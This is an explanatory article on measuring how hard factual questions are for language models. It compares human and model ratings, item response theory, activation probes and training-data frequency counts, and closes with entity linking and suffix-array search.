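# Measuring how difficult factual questions are for language models without relying on human ratings

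## What makes a factual question difficult for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict which words come next from a very large amount of text, and it learns many facts in the process. People who build, buy or study these models usually test which facts a model has learned by asking closed-book questions, which the model must answer from its training, without search or documents. Each question, together with its accepted answer, is called an item. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 items. One asks for the date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, and another asks how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season. Models with access to search answer nearly all the items correctly, so the set tests memory only when tools are banned.

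The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes only questions about a single fact with one distinct answer. The answer must be a name, a number or a term, because a model could answer yes-or-no questions by guessing. The fact must not change over time, unless the question specifies a date. Wikipedia must also support the answer, so the fact was probably in the model's training data. This last rule is sensible, but it excludes facts too obscure for Wikipedia.

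### What an average hides

The main result of a closed-book test is usually accuracy, the share of items that a model answers correctly. Suppose a test has 800 items on famous facts and 200 on rare ones. Model A gets 90% of the famous items and 30% of the rare ones right, for a total of 720 + 60 = 780. Model B gets 80% and 70% right, for a total of 640 + 140 = 780. Both score 78%, so the score doesn't show that model B is much better for questions about rare facts, such as one about a forgotten composer.

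Gaps of this kind appear in real models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and compared those from the least-visited fifth of pages with those from the most-visited fifth. They first tested whether a model had stored each fact by giving it the original passage up to the point where the answer comes. Gemini-3-Pro passed this test for 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. When they then asked ordinary questions about the stored facts, the model could produce 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Most of its trouble with rare facts was therefore in recalling ones it had stored, and a single accuracy figure would have shown neither the gap nor its source.

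Rare facts matter partly because there are so many of them. Together they are called the long tail, in contrast to the few facts that are mentioned everywhere. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, found no agreed definition of the long tail. It treats low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for membership, and notes that public leaderboards rarely break scores down by how common the facts are. According to *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), existing tests define the tail either by how popular the entity in the question is or by how often something occurs in a body of text. These two measures can classify the same item differently.

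### Three things that go by the name of difficulty

A question is hard for people if few of them can answer it, and obscure if little has been written about the fact. For testing models, difficulty means how likely models are to fail the question, whatever the cause. The three often go together, so it is easy to use one as a stand-in for another. The invented examples below show cases where they differ. The last column is a reasonable guess, not a measurement.

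| Invented item | For people | In writing | For models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the atomic number of hafnium? | Few know it | In every periodic table | Nearly all pass |
| Who tuned Albert Einstein's piano in 1912? (Imagine that one surviving letter names the tuner.) | Almost nobody knows | One letter | Nearly all fail |
| What colour is the door of the village hall in a certain hamlet? | Every resident knows | Nowhere | Nearly all fail |

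Human raters would probably place the hafnium question near the hard end of the scale, but it is easier than that for language models. A scale based on the fame of the person in the question would rate the one about Einstein's piano tuner as easy, because Einstein's name is all over the web. That rating would also be wrong, because little text connects Einstein with the tuner.

Obscurity is only one cause of difficulty. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that follow the order of the source text with questions that reverse it. A model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Obscurity cannot explain this difference, because the amount of writing about each fact is the same in both directions. Reversed questions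 were no longer harder when the answers were multiple-choice.

The difficulty of a question can also depend on how the model is run. Many current models can "think", or write intermediate text before they answer. Calderon and colleagues found that this raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points and of popular facts by 11.3. The effect of wording is less clear. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) includes a set of questions built on fixed templates, to separate the difficulty of the phrasing from the difficulty of recalling the fact. Calderon and colleagues found no effect of phrasing in 104 statistical comparisons, although they only compared wordings close to the source text with more natural ones.

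Some difficulty comes from the answer key. One item in the set from Haas and colleagues asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The accepted answer is 8,282, and a model that answered 8,333 failed under the original grading rules but passed once the key allowed a range. Pan and colleagues collected 1,094 questions on which reliable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best model in their test, Kimi-K3, gave at least one verified answer and no wrong ones on about 98% of the questions, and gave all the verified answers on 52%. How difficult these questions are therefore depends on whether the grading requires one verified answer or all of them.

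Some question sets are difficult by design. When several questions shared a source, Haas and colleagues kept one that three leading models had all failed, if there was one, and at the end they dropped questions that all the leading models could answer. This selection keeps a test useful as models improve, but it is also part of why the questions are difficult, so low scores on such a set are weak evidence of how obscure the facts are.

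### Right, wrong and unanswered

A model can fail an item in two ways: it can hallucinate, giving a false or invented answer as fact, or it can abstain, declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Because these failures have very different consequences, graders usually sort answers into three classes: correct, incorrect and not attempted. They need rules for borderline cases. Haas and colleagues count a list of guesses that never settles on one as not attempted, but they count "I'm not sure, but I think it was James" as incorrect if it was not James.

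Their results show that accuracy alone can mislead, because it doesn't separate wrong answers from unattempted questions. DeepSeek R1 answered 32.7% of the items correctly and Claude Opus 4 only 19.2%, but DeepSeek R1 attempted 96.4% of the items and Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5%. DeepSeek R1 therefore got 63.7% of the items wrong, nearly four times Claude Opus 4's 16.3%.

Accuracy on a single item also doesn't show whether models admit ignorance or give wrong answers. If 10 models in 100 get a question right, it is equally difficult by accuracy whether the other 90 say they don't know or each name the wrong person. The first case is fairly safe, but in the second, most people who ask the question will be misinformed.

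Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, turned this into formulas. Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partly correct ones (right, but at the wrong level of detail), *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the abstentions. Then:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

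The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so it is the share of a model's failures that are false answers. It measures what a model does when it lacks the answer. The rate is about 95% for DeepSeek R1 and 20% for Claude Opus 4. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for an abstention, so even a model that refused every question would score 0, enough to have placed it fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

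In late 2025, the best net score on the 6,000 questions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 4.8, and the best accuracy was 39%. On v1.1, the October 2026 version that removed questions that had become too easy, the top net score is 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) and the top accuracy is 68% (Claude Fable 5.1). A third model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Knowing many answers is still a partly separate skill from declining to answer when unsure, and a difficulty scale might predict failures of one but not the other.

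### When the question is false

People also ask questions that contain a mistake, and the only correct answer is to point it out. False acceptance means going along with a false statement or with a false assumption in a question.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) recombines pieces of real names to produce questions in bulk about things that do not exist. One invented name, "Methods in Intelligent Human", sounds like an academic conference. If a model answers "Where did Methods in Intelligent Human take place?" with the name of a city, Jung and Gonen count the reply as a hallucination. It is also a false acceptance, because the question supplied the error. The distinction is worth keeping because the form of the question makes a large difference. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model run on its lowest reasoning setting, treated invented events, works and places as real in about 5% of cases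 when asked whether they existed, but in 80% when asked a question that assumed they did, such as where they took place.

False assumptions can also be about real things. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, built questions on false claims about health, science and general knowledge, and reasoning models left between 26% and 42% of those claims unchallenged. The true fact may be well known in such cases, so it is unclear whether a scale of obscurity helps much in predicting which models will accept the false claim.

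### Three ways to build a scale

To separate results on famous facts from results on rare ones, an evaluator has to place every item on a scale of how well known it is. There are three broad ways to get such a scale.

People or another language model can rate how obscure or hard each question seems. This method is simple, but the questions that seem hard to raters may not be the ones models get wrong.

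Researchers can also estimate a question's difficulty from exposure, which is how often a fact or entity appears in a model's training data. One measure of exposure is the co-occurrence count, the number of training passages that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers often use a popularity proxy instead, a public statistic such as the Wikipedia page views that Calderon and colleagues used.

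The remaining method is to give the items to many models and record which answers are correct in a response matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each item. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models developed for studying human exams, uses this matrix to jointly estimate each item's difficulty and each model's ability. This method comes closest to measuring difficulty itself, but it doesn't explain why an item is difficult.

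### How to tell whether a scale works

Researchers often compare such scales using rank correlation, which measures how closely two lists agree on the order of the same items. For example, suppose five items, A to E, are ordered from the most written about to the least, and 10%, 30%, 20%, 70% and 90% of models fail them, respectively. Ordering the items from the lowest failure rate to the highest gives the same list, except that B and C are swapped. Spearman's rank correlation, the most common version, is 0.9 here. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Kendall's version compares pairs of items. Nine of the ten possible pairs are in the same order on both lists and one is reversed, which gives (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Ranks are useful here because counts range from a handful to many millions, so a few very famous items would dominate a correlation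 computed on the raw numbers.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a model passes or fails each item. It is the chance that the measure ranks a randomly chosen failed item above a randomly chosen passed one. Suppose a model fails C and E and passes A, B and D, which gives six pairs of one failed and one passed item. Ranking by obscurity puts the failed item higher in every pair except C and D, where the model failed the better-documented fact. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would score 1.

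*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) counted how often the word sequences in a question occurred in the 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of a model's training text. On general-knowledge questions, these counts only weakly distinguished correct answers from false ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The probability that the model gave to its answer did better. This is limited evidence about counting facts, because a question's wording can be common even when the fact it concerns is rare.

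Both statistics depend on which items are in the pool. If a test contains only very obscure facts, the items vary little in obscurity, and even a good measure can look useless. The statistics also depend on what counts as failure. A scale could predict low accuracy well but hallucination poorly if models tend to abstain on the items it marks as obscure.

A comparison of the scales therefore has to answer two questions. The first is which scale best predicts whether a model will get an item it has not yet seen wrong, and whether it will do so by inventing an answer, abstaining or accepting a false premise. The second is how the choice of scale affects claims about rare facts. A developer who reports that a model has become reliable on rare facts has first had to decide which facts are rare, and page views, co-occurrence counts and the failures of earlier models may not identify the same facts.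 If "rare" ends up meaning "often failed", the finding that models do badly on rare facts is true by definition and provides no information about rarity.

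## Do ratings by people or by models match what models get wrong?

Long before language models existed, exam boards estimated how hard a question was by asking experts or trying it on people. Either method could supply a difficulty scale for testing models, so together they make a natural baseline. Counting training text or fitting statistics to model answers is worth the trouble only if it predicts model failures better than a person's judgement does.

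In *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2025) sort difficulty measures by whether people or models supply them and whether they rest on judgement or performance. The four resulting kinds are human ratings, human pass rates, model ratings and model failures. Papers tend to call all four "difficulty", so a method that predicts how students do can be mistaken for one that predicts how models do.

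### How people measure difficulty

In an absolute judgement, a rater estimates the difficulty of one question as a number, such as the share of students who will get it right. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two questions and picks the harder one. Comparing may be easier than estimating a number, but it takes far more judgements, since 60 questions make 1,770 pairs.

A pass rate is the share of test-takers who answer a question correctly. Researchers use it to check raters' judgments because it measures performance rather than opinion. But it depends on who takes the test: medical students and bus drivers would have very different pass rates on a question about blood thinners. Pass rates are also expensive to collect. Each of the US medical licensing questions discussed below comes with trial answers from over 300 medical students, while a developer who has just written 1,000 trivia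 questions has no comparable data.

In *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts*, Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues (2026) reviewed older studies of how well experts predict pass rates and found correlations from about 0 to 0.9. Averaging over judges helps. Pooled estimates reached 0.72 to 0.83 in one study, while individual raters in another ranged from 0.40 to 0.85. One group stayed below 0.50 despite a lot of training. In another study, the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.66 after judges saw how test-takers had done, but the higher figure covers the same items whose results they had seen. Kolesnikova and colleagues found no study of human experts that ran pairwise comparison and absolute judgement independently and scored them the same way, although pairwise comparison is reputed to be better.

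Those experts were predicting how difficult questions would be for people. How well such predictions carry over to a language model also depends on how closely human pass rates match the model's failures, which good judgement can't change. A rating that aims at human difficulty can therefore predict model failures only as well as human pass rates do, even if the rater knows every pass rate exactly.

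### Where people and models part ways

In an early large comparison of several model families, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that questions people find easy also tend to be easy for models. But it found no level of difficulty low enough for users to rely on the answers. Early models often avoided a question, whereas the larger and more heavily tuned ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. Human expectations therefore predicted the average success rate fairly well, but were a poor guide to when a model would abstain. The models are now several generations old, and the abstention result in particular may not hold for current ones.

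For recall of facts, the most relevant comparison comes from Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024) in *Do great minds think alike?* They took questions from Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question is a series of clues that get easier. They made one item from the first clue, another from the first two, and so on, for 3,042 items in all. Then they fitted CAIMIRA, a version of IRT, to the answers of 155 players and about 70 computer systems, including language models and search tools.

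Ordinary IRT gives each item one difficulty, so if a history question is harder than a science question, it has to be harder for everyone. CAIMIRA instead gives each human player or system several skills, and gives each item a difficulty on each skill and weights for how much each skill matters. Adding skills improved the fit up to five skills, and hardly at all after that. The larger models often beat the players on history questions, such as who died from a crossbow bolt while besieging a particular castle. The players did better when the clues described a story without naming anyone in it, and GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest systems, at best matched an individual player on those questions.

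This result is useful for designing tests because the answer could be equally famous in both cases, and the difference was how directly the clues pointed to it. There are a few reasons for caution. The players were enthusiasts, and most had answered only a few dozen questions, so Gor and colleagues merged many of them into artificial group players. The questions had been online since 2011 and could have been in the training data. Some of the five skills may separate search tools from everything else, rather than people from models. The 2024 gap on indirect clues could well have closed by now.

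Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, made a broader comparison, using 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, and four exams with difficulty figures from real students. As raters, the models saw each question with its correct answer and estimated how hard it was for students. As test-takers, they answered the questions themselves, and Li and colleagues used the simplest form of IRT to estimate each question's difficulty from the results. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each set of estimates and the questions' difficulty for students.

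| Exam | Items | Model ratings, average | Model ratings, best model | Models' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.36 (GPT-5) | 0.13 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 (GPT-4.1) | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.50 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.30 |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.56 (Qwen2.5-32B) | 0.39 |

The last column matters most for using human difficulty as a scale, and all its values are low. Li and colleagues conclude that the models' answers match human difficulty even less well than the models' ratings do. This is true when the answers are compared with the better raters, but against the average rater the two columns are practically the same.

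The ratings also agreed more with one another than with the students, especially among stronger models. Averaging over models doesn't cancel out these shared errors. On SAT maths, combining the best raters raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, but adding models beyond the fourteenth lowered it. On the medical exam, adding models lowered the correlation from the start.

The main reason for the mismatch seems to be that models pass most of what students fail. On the medical exam, 75.6% of all items were solved by at least 90% of the models. The figure was still 70.4% among the third of items that students found hardest, so students' difficulty with a question was a very weak predictor of whether models would struggle with it. The relationship was stronger in SAT maths, where the figures were 54.6% overall and 32.2% among the hardest third. Of the third of items easiest for students, at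 most 1.3% were too hard for more than half of the models. This fits the 2024 finding that questions easy for people are usually easy for models, but it doesn't settle whether there is a safe zone, since a single model could fail one easy question in twenty without affecting this figure.

High scores also weaken the correlations as evidence, because no method can rank items by difficulty if every model answers them correctly. Human difficulty might predict model errors better on harder closed-book tests such as *AA-Omniscience*. Many of the exam questions are also multiple-choice, so some correct answers are probably lucky guesses. Still, the medical exam relies most on knowledge and has the weakest match between human difficulty and model errors of the four exams, which is a bad sign for using human difficulty in tests of factual recall.

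A mismatch also appears in marking, which is a quite different task. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, pooled 890 results on models that score children's short written answers. Some of the questions that were easiest for human markers to score were the hardest for models.

### Asking a model for a rating

Models are much cheaper raters than experts. Most studies of model ratings judge them by how well they predict difficulty for humans, and newer models do this better. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, asked 12 models to rate questions from two medical exams. Claude Opus 5's ratings correlated best with difficulty for humans, at 0.44 and 0.49. The winning entry in a 2024 competition on the first exam's questions had reached about 0.25, even though it was trained for the task.

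Better instructions didn't help models rate difficulty much. Xiong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5 several hundred questions along with their real difficulty and had it write a guide to what makes them hard. Models used more of the rating scale with the guide. Without it, none of the three GPT-5.6 models had rated any question above 72 out of 100. But all five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, ranked the questions less accurately with the guide, and the declines ranged from slight to clear.

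The guides describe one source of difficulty on the exam for physician assistants, which is a specific fact that test-takers can't work out from the case. In one question, a patient with several conditions in her medical history wants a copper contraceptive coil, and the test-taker has to know that Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism, rules it out. One guide includes a warning to raters not to mark such questions as easy just because the fact is elementary for a language model. This is the hafnium problem in reverse, because a model trained on many textbooks is poorly suited to identifying which facts students haven't learned.

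A variation is to have the model act as a student and calculate difficulty from its answers. In tests by Li and colleagues, telling a model to be a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Much more specific instructions can work. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, told models which of five fraction skills each imaginary student had mastered, such as borrowing from the whole number. For one Gemini model, the correlation with the difficulty found by 536 real pupils rose from 0.24 to 0.86, and to 0.90 when the mix of skills matched the real class. The test used 15 questions, and the method requires a list of the skills involved. It's hard to see what that list would be for trivia, where knowing one composer's birthplace is little evidence of knowing another's.

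The results are worse when the target is the model's own failures. Li and colleagues checked whether models gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions they got wrong, and the average AUROC was 0.56, barely above chance. GPT-5 did best with 0.67. They call this a lack of introspection, which seems too strong, because the models had seen the correct answers and were asked how hard the items were for students. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, ran a fairer test in which two models rated the difficulty of questions without that framing. On three sets of questions, many of them with images, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60. Both models were small and the tasks called for reasoning more than recall, so the result may not carry over to the best current models on factual questions.

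### Turning comparisons into a scale

Pairwise comparisons produce a list of winners and losers, and a test needs a score for each question. The usual way to get from one to the other is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each question *i* a strength *β*ᵢ, and the probability that a rater picks *i* as harder than *j* is:

P(*i* harder than *j*) = exp(*β*ᵢ) / (exp(*β*ᵢ) + exp(*β*ⱼ))

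A computer then estimates the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose question A beats B in three comparisons out of four. The formula gives 0.75 when A's strength is about 1.1 above B's. If B also beats C three times out of four, A's strength is about 2.2 above C's, and the formula predicts that A would win 90% of comparisons with C, even if no rater has seen that pair, so raters can skip most pairs. Ballon and colleagues had 1,876 algebra problems, which make 1,758,750 pairs, and used only 33,768 comparisons.

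The simplest IRT model has the same mathematical form as Bradley–Terry, but it compares a test-taker with a question instead of comparing two questions. It is also fitted to right and wrong answers, whereas Bradley–Terry scores made from a model's comparisons still reflect the model's opinions, however precise they look.

In mathematics, these scores predict human difficulty well. Kolesnikova and colleagues compared formats on primary-school maths, using three models and 60 items from each of six topics. On average, absolute ratings correlated at 0.49 with pupils' results, while pairwise comparisons correlated at 0.73. Much of the gap came from the crude way of asking for absolute ratings. Their correlation rose to 0.67 when the researchers added two examples of known difficulty and averaged over all the numbers a model might have given, weighted by their probabilities. Ballon and colleagues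 report a correlation of at least 0.80 with human labels on their algebra problems, but GPT-4o supplied some of those labels by extrapolating from competitions that experts had rated.

Models were worse at judging the difficulty of medical questions. In Xiong and colleagues' study, the seven models that compared pairs of questions picked the harder one only 52% to 64% of the time, when chance is 50%. Swapping the order of the two questions changed the answer for 15% to 37% of pairs, depending on the model and exam. These were open models, weaker than the best commercial ones, but the subject probably matters too. You can see when a sum has large numbers or several steps, but the wording of a factual question doesn't show whether people have learned the fact. Trivia is much more like medicine than arithmetic in this respect.

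There is less evidence on whether the scores predict model failures. OpenAI's o3 solved 83.5% of the algebra problems, and Ballon and colleagues note that the problems it got wrong were not necessarily the ones it had judged hardest. They present the method as a way to score problems that no person or model can yet solve, where the scores could not be checked against failures. That may be reasonable in mathematics, but it seems risky for obscure facts, because a rater that has never come across a fact may be unable to tell how obscure it is.

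### Reading difficulty from inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question, may contain information about difficulty that its stated ratings leave out. Researchers can fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict difficulty before the model starts to answer.

Such a probe's predictions depend on the labels researchers fit it to. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), the best probes reached a correlation of 0.88 with difficulty for human contestants on one set of maths problems, and 0.58 with difficulty for language models on another. The difference could have come from the problems, but Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* by using the same set of about 4,000 school mathematics competition problems for both targets. Their probes reached correlations of 0.83 to 0.87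 with difficulty for students, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate.

Noise may partly explain the odd result that a model's activations are a better guide to students' failures than to its own. The researchers estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from five attempts at each problem, so each estimate could take only six values, and a model that rarely fails will have many problems tied at the highest value. But noise can't fully explain the result, because the smaller Qwen models had 50 attempts per problem and still didn't exceed 0.64.

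The same experiment is also the most direct evidence here that human and model difficulty diverge as models improve. When GPT-OSS-20B had more room to reason, the correlation between the probe's estimate of model difficulty and the students' difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. At every reasoning level, the probe, which learns from the model itself, predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did, even though human difficulty is a better guide in competition mathematics than in medicine.

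Zhu and colleagues counted a question as easy if the model answered it correctly three times out of three, and trained a small neural network to predict this from the model's last layer of activations. On two of their question sets, the network's AUROC was 0.94 and 0.93, compared with 0.52 and 0.50 for ratings the same model gave when asked. The activations evidently contained information about difficulty that the model's ratings didn't reflect.

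These methods have mostly been useful for deciding which model should handle a question, or how long it should spend on it. They have serious drawbacks as a common scale for a test. Each probe works for one model, requires access to its activations, and needs a large set of questions that the same model has already answered. Because the probe is trained on that model's failures, it can't independently show that obscure facts cause them. None of the probes above was built for pure factual recall, but Lugoloobi and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar signals were stronger on factual questions than on mathematics, so the approach may transfer.

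### Scoring the wrong answers

One recent method targets model difficulty and includes factual questions. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, start from the idea that a question is hard when many wrong answers look about equally good. They give a model the question and its correct answer, and ask for up to 20 wrong answers, each with a plausibility score from 0 to 100. Models tend to list famous names first, so the method lowers the scores of candidates with many Wikipedia page views. It then divides each score by the total, so that the shares *p*ᵢ of the *N* candidates add up to 1, and calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

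difficulty = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ / log₂ *N*

With four wrong answers at 25% each, the difficulty is 1, the maximum. If one has 85% and the others 5% each, it is about 0.42. The method therefore rates a question with one very tempting wrong answer as easier than one with four moderately tempting ones. Questions about common misconceptions have such an answer, so the method could underrate their difficulty.

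Mozafari and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 questions from each of four sets. Natural Questions and TriviaQA consist mostly of simple factual questions, while questions in the other two sets need several steps of reasoning. They split each set at the median difficulty score and compared how ten models did on the two halves, using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread. The method scored 0.94 on Natural Questions and 0.75 on TriviaQA. Direct ratings from the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.03 and 0.46. Wikipedia page views scored 0.15 and −0.27. A negative value means models did worse on the supposedly easier half.

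This is good evidence that the method beats asking for a rating, but the figures look more impressive than they are. This version of Cohen's *d* divides by the variation between models, not between questions. If the ten models' accuracies typically differ by about 10 percentage points, a 10-point gap between the easy and hard halves is enough for a *d* of 1. The researchers calculated the rank correlations with model success, −0.96 and −0.88, after grouping questions by how many of the ten models answered correctly and averaging the difficulty within each group. Averaging over many questions removes most of the scatter, so a measure that is only modestly informative about single questions can still put the group averages in nearly perfect order.

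The results also depend on which model does the rating and whether its prompt includes the correct answer. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the rater, *d* fell to 0.39 and 0.35. Without the correct answer, the larger model's scores fell to 0.63 and 0.66, but this matters less for test designers because they have an answer key.

Six people also sorted 240 of the questions into easy and hard, and agreed with the method about 70% of the time. Mozafari and colleagues treat this as evidence for the method, but it is weak evidence if human and model difficulty differ as much as the exam studies suggest. They also propose using the score to warn of hallucination, but their graders recorded only whether each answer was correct, so we can't tell from the test whether a high score predicts invented answers or abstentions.

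## How is a fact's frequency in training data counted?

A count of training text measures how much text about a fact a model could have been trained on, which neither people nor models can rate reliably. To produce the count, the evaluator chooses a corpus (a body of text), decides what to count in it, finds where the text refers to those things, and converts the counts into a scale. A poor choice at any of these steps can make an obscure fact look well known.

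In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question asking in what city the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They did this for thousands of questions and compared the counts with models' accuracy. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

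### Choosing the corpus

The best corpus for counting is the text the tested model was trained on. Kandpal and colleagues had this text for two families of open models, BLOOM (trained on the ROOTS corpus, which its developers published) and GPT-Neo (trained on the Pile). OpenAI hadn't published the training data for the GPT-3 family, so Kandpal and colleagues counted in a much smaller public collection and scaled up the numbers. They put those results in an appendix because of the uncertainty.

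Counting in a different corpus often ranks facts in much the same order. Counts of the same TriviaQA facts in five corpora had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, and the lowest all involved Wikipedia. But TriviaQA mostly asks about facts with 100 to 100,000 documents in the Pile. The agreement is probably weaker among very rare facts, because one extra document can change the rank of a fact that has only three.

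Even with a published corpus, counts can be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues left out the books for copyright reasons. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, avoided such gaps by training 12 models only on English Wikipedia, about 3.6 billion tokens. They therefore know all the text these models were trained on and when in training each piece appeared. But the models are small, with at most 1 billion parameters, and have learned far fewer facts than commercial ones.

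### Deciding what to count

The simplest method is to count the documents that mention the subject of the question. This would rate the question about Einstein's piano tuner as easy, because it ignores the answer. Kandpal and colleagues found that counts of the subject alone and of the answer alone correlated with accuracy over all the questions, but not among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. A scale of obscurity has to work for these questions, which is a strong reason to count the documents that mention both. The accuracy of Gottesman and colleagues' models also tracked this joint count more closely than either single count.

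A document can mention both names without stating the fact. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% had some relevant information, and the remaining 40% had none. The share of matching documents that don't state the fact probably varies a lot between facts, because two famous names appear together by chance much more often than two obscure ones. This variation could change how facts rank by frequency, whereas a constant share would not.

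The rule for picking a question's subject can also make the question look much easier than it is. When a question named several things, Kandpal and colleagues used the one that appeared most often with the answer. One question asks which New York building William Van Alen designed, describing it as the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. The answer is the Chrysler Building, and far more pages must mention it with New York than with its architect. If the program recognises "New York" as a place, it will probably count the pages that mention the building with New York instead of those that mention it with Van Alen.

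The size of the unit counted also matters. A long document may mention Dante on the first page and Florence on the last. If a model processes the document in pieces, the two names may never appear in the same piece. Gottesman and colleagues therefore count chunks, the stretches of text that the model processes at one time.

Some questions have no named subject to count, such as "Who said 'I think, therefore I am'?" Zhang and colleagues argue that counting word sequences suits these better. They cut each question into overlapping sequences of one to five tokens and look up each one in the corpus. A single word can be a sequence of several tokens, as "Manifesto" is of three ("Man", "if" and "esto"). Five-token sequences often don't occur in the corpus. The larger problem is still that the wording can be common when the fact is rare: none of the sequences in a question about who wrote the *Communist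 Manifesto* includes Marx or Engels.

### Finding the names in the text

The quickest way to find a name is to search for its exact letters. In a corpus of trillions of tokens this needs a special index, and Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built one from a suffix array. Suppose the whole corpus is the word "banana". Its suffixes are the strings that run from each letter to the end, and in alphabetical order they are:

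a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

To count how often "an" occurs, a computer finds the first and last suffixes that start with "an". The list is alphabetical, so all of these are next to each other and the computer doesn't have to read the rest. Here they are "ana" and "anana", so the count is two. Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens from four public corpora in this way. On one of these, with 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common it is. The index takes about 10 terabytes of disk space but doesn't need specialised chips. *What's In My Big Data?* (WIMBD, 2023) describes another set of tools for counting and searching training text. These tools use the search engine Elasticsearch.

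These searches match exact text, so they can count passages about something else and miss passages that use a different name. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of "Buffalo", which can mean a city in New York State, the Buffalo Bills football team or an animal. A search for "Buffalo" counts all three. A search for "Buffalo Bills" leaves out the city and the animal, but misses passages that call the team "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team".

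The alternative is entity linking, in which a program uses the context to decide which person, place or thing a name refers to, and tags it with a unique identifier. Kandpal and colleagues used an existing linker, which took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text. Gottesman and colleagues combine three sources of tags:

- Hyperlinks that Wikipedia's editors added by hand are the most reliable, but editors usually link only the first mention on a page.
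- A newer entity linker tags the other places where a name appears.
- A coreference program groups phrases that refer to the same thing, so that "the team" can get the same tag as "Buffalo Bills".

On the page about the quarterback Josh Allen, this method tags one "Buffalo" as the team and another as the city.

Gottesman and colleagues tested their entity-based index by looking up 1,000 entities with it and with four kinds of string search. The string searches used either the standard name alone or the name plus its known aliases, and were either case-sensitive or case-insensitive. Two of the four imitate infini-gram and WIMBD, which the researchers didn't run. A language model then judged whether the retrieved passages mentioned the right entity. Entity-based search found more correct mentions than string search for 66.3% to 80.4% of the entities, depending on the kind of string search.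 Its precision, the share of retrieved passages that were correct, stayed at 97% or above however many passages it returned. The precision of string search fell to 84% for case-sensitive searches of standard names, and to 27% for case-insensitive searches of names and aliases.

I'd expect aliases to help, and they made string search worse. 

Searching for a subject's aliases as well as its standard name finds more passages about it, but also passages about other things with the same alias. The known aliases of Buffalo, New York, include "The Queen City" and "City of Light", but Cincinnati is also called the Queen City, and Paris is called the City of Light. Ignoring capitalization adds matches to ordinary phrases. A search for the short story "The Message" would then match any sentence containing the words "the message".

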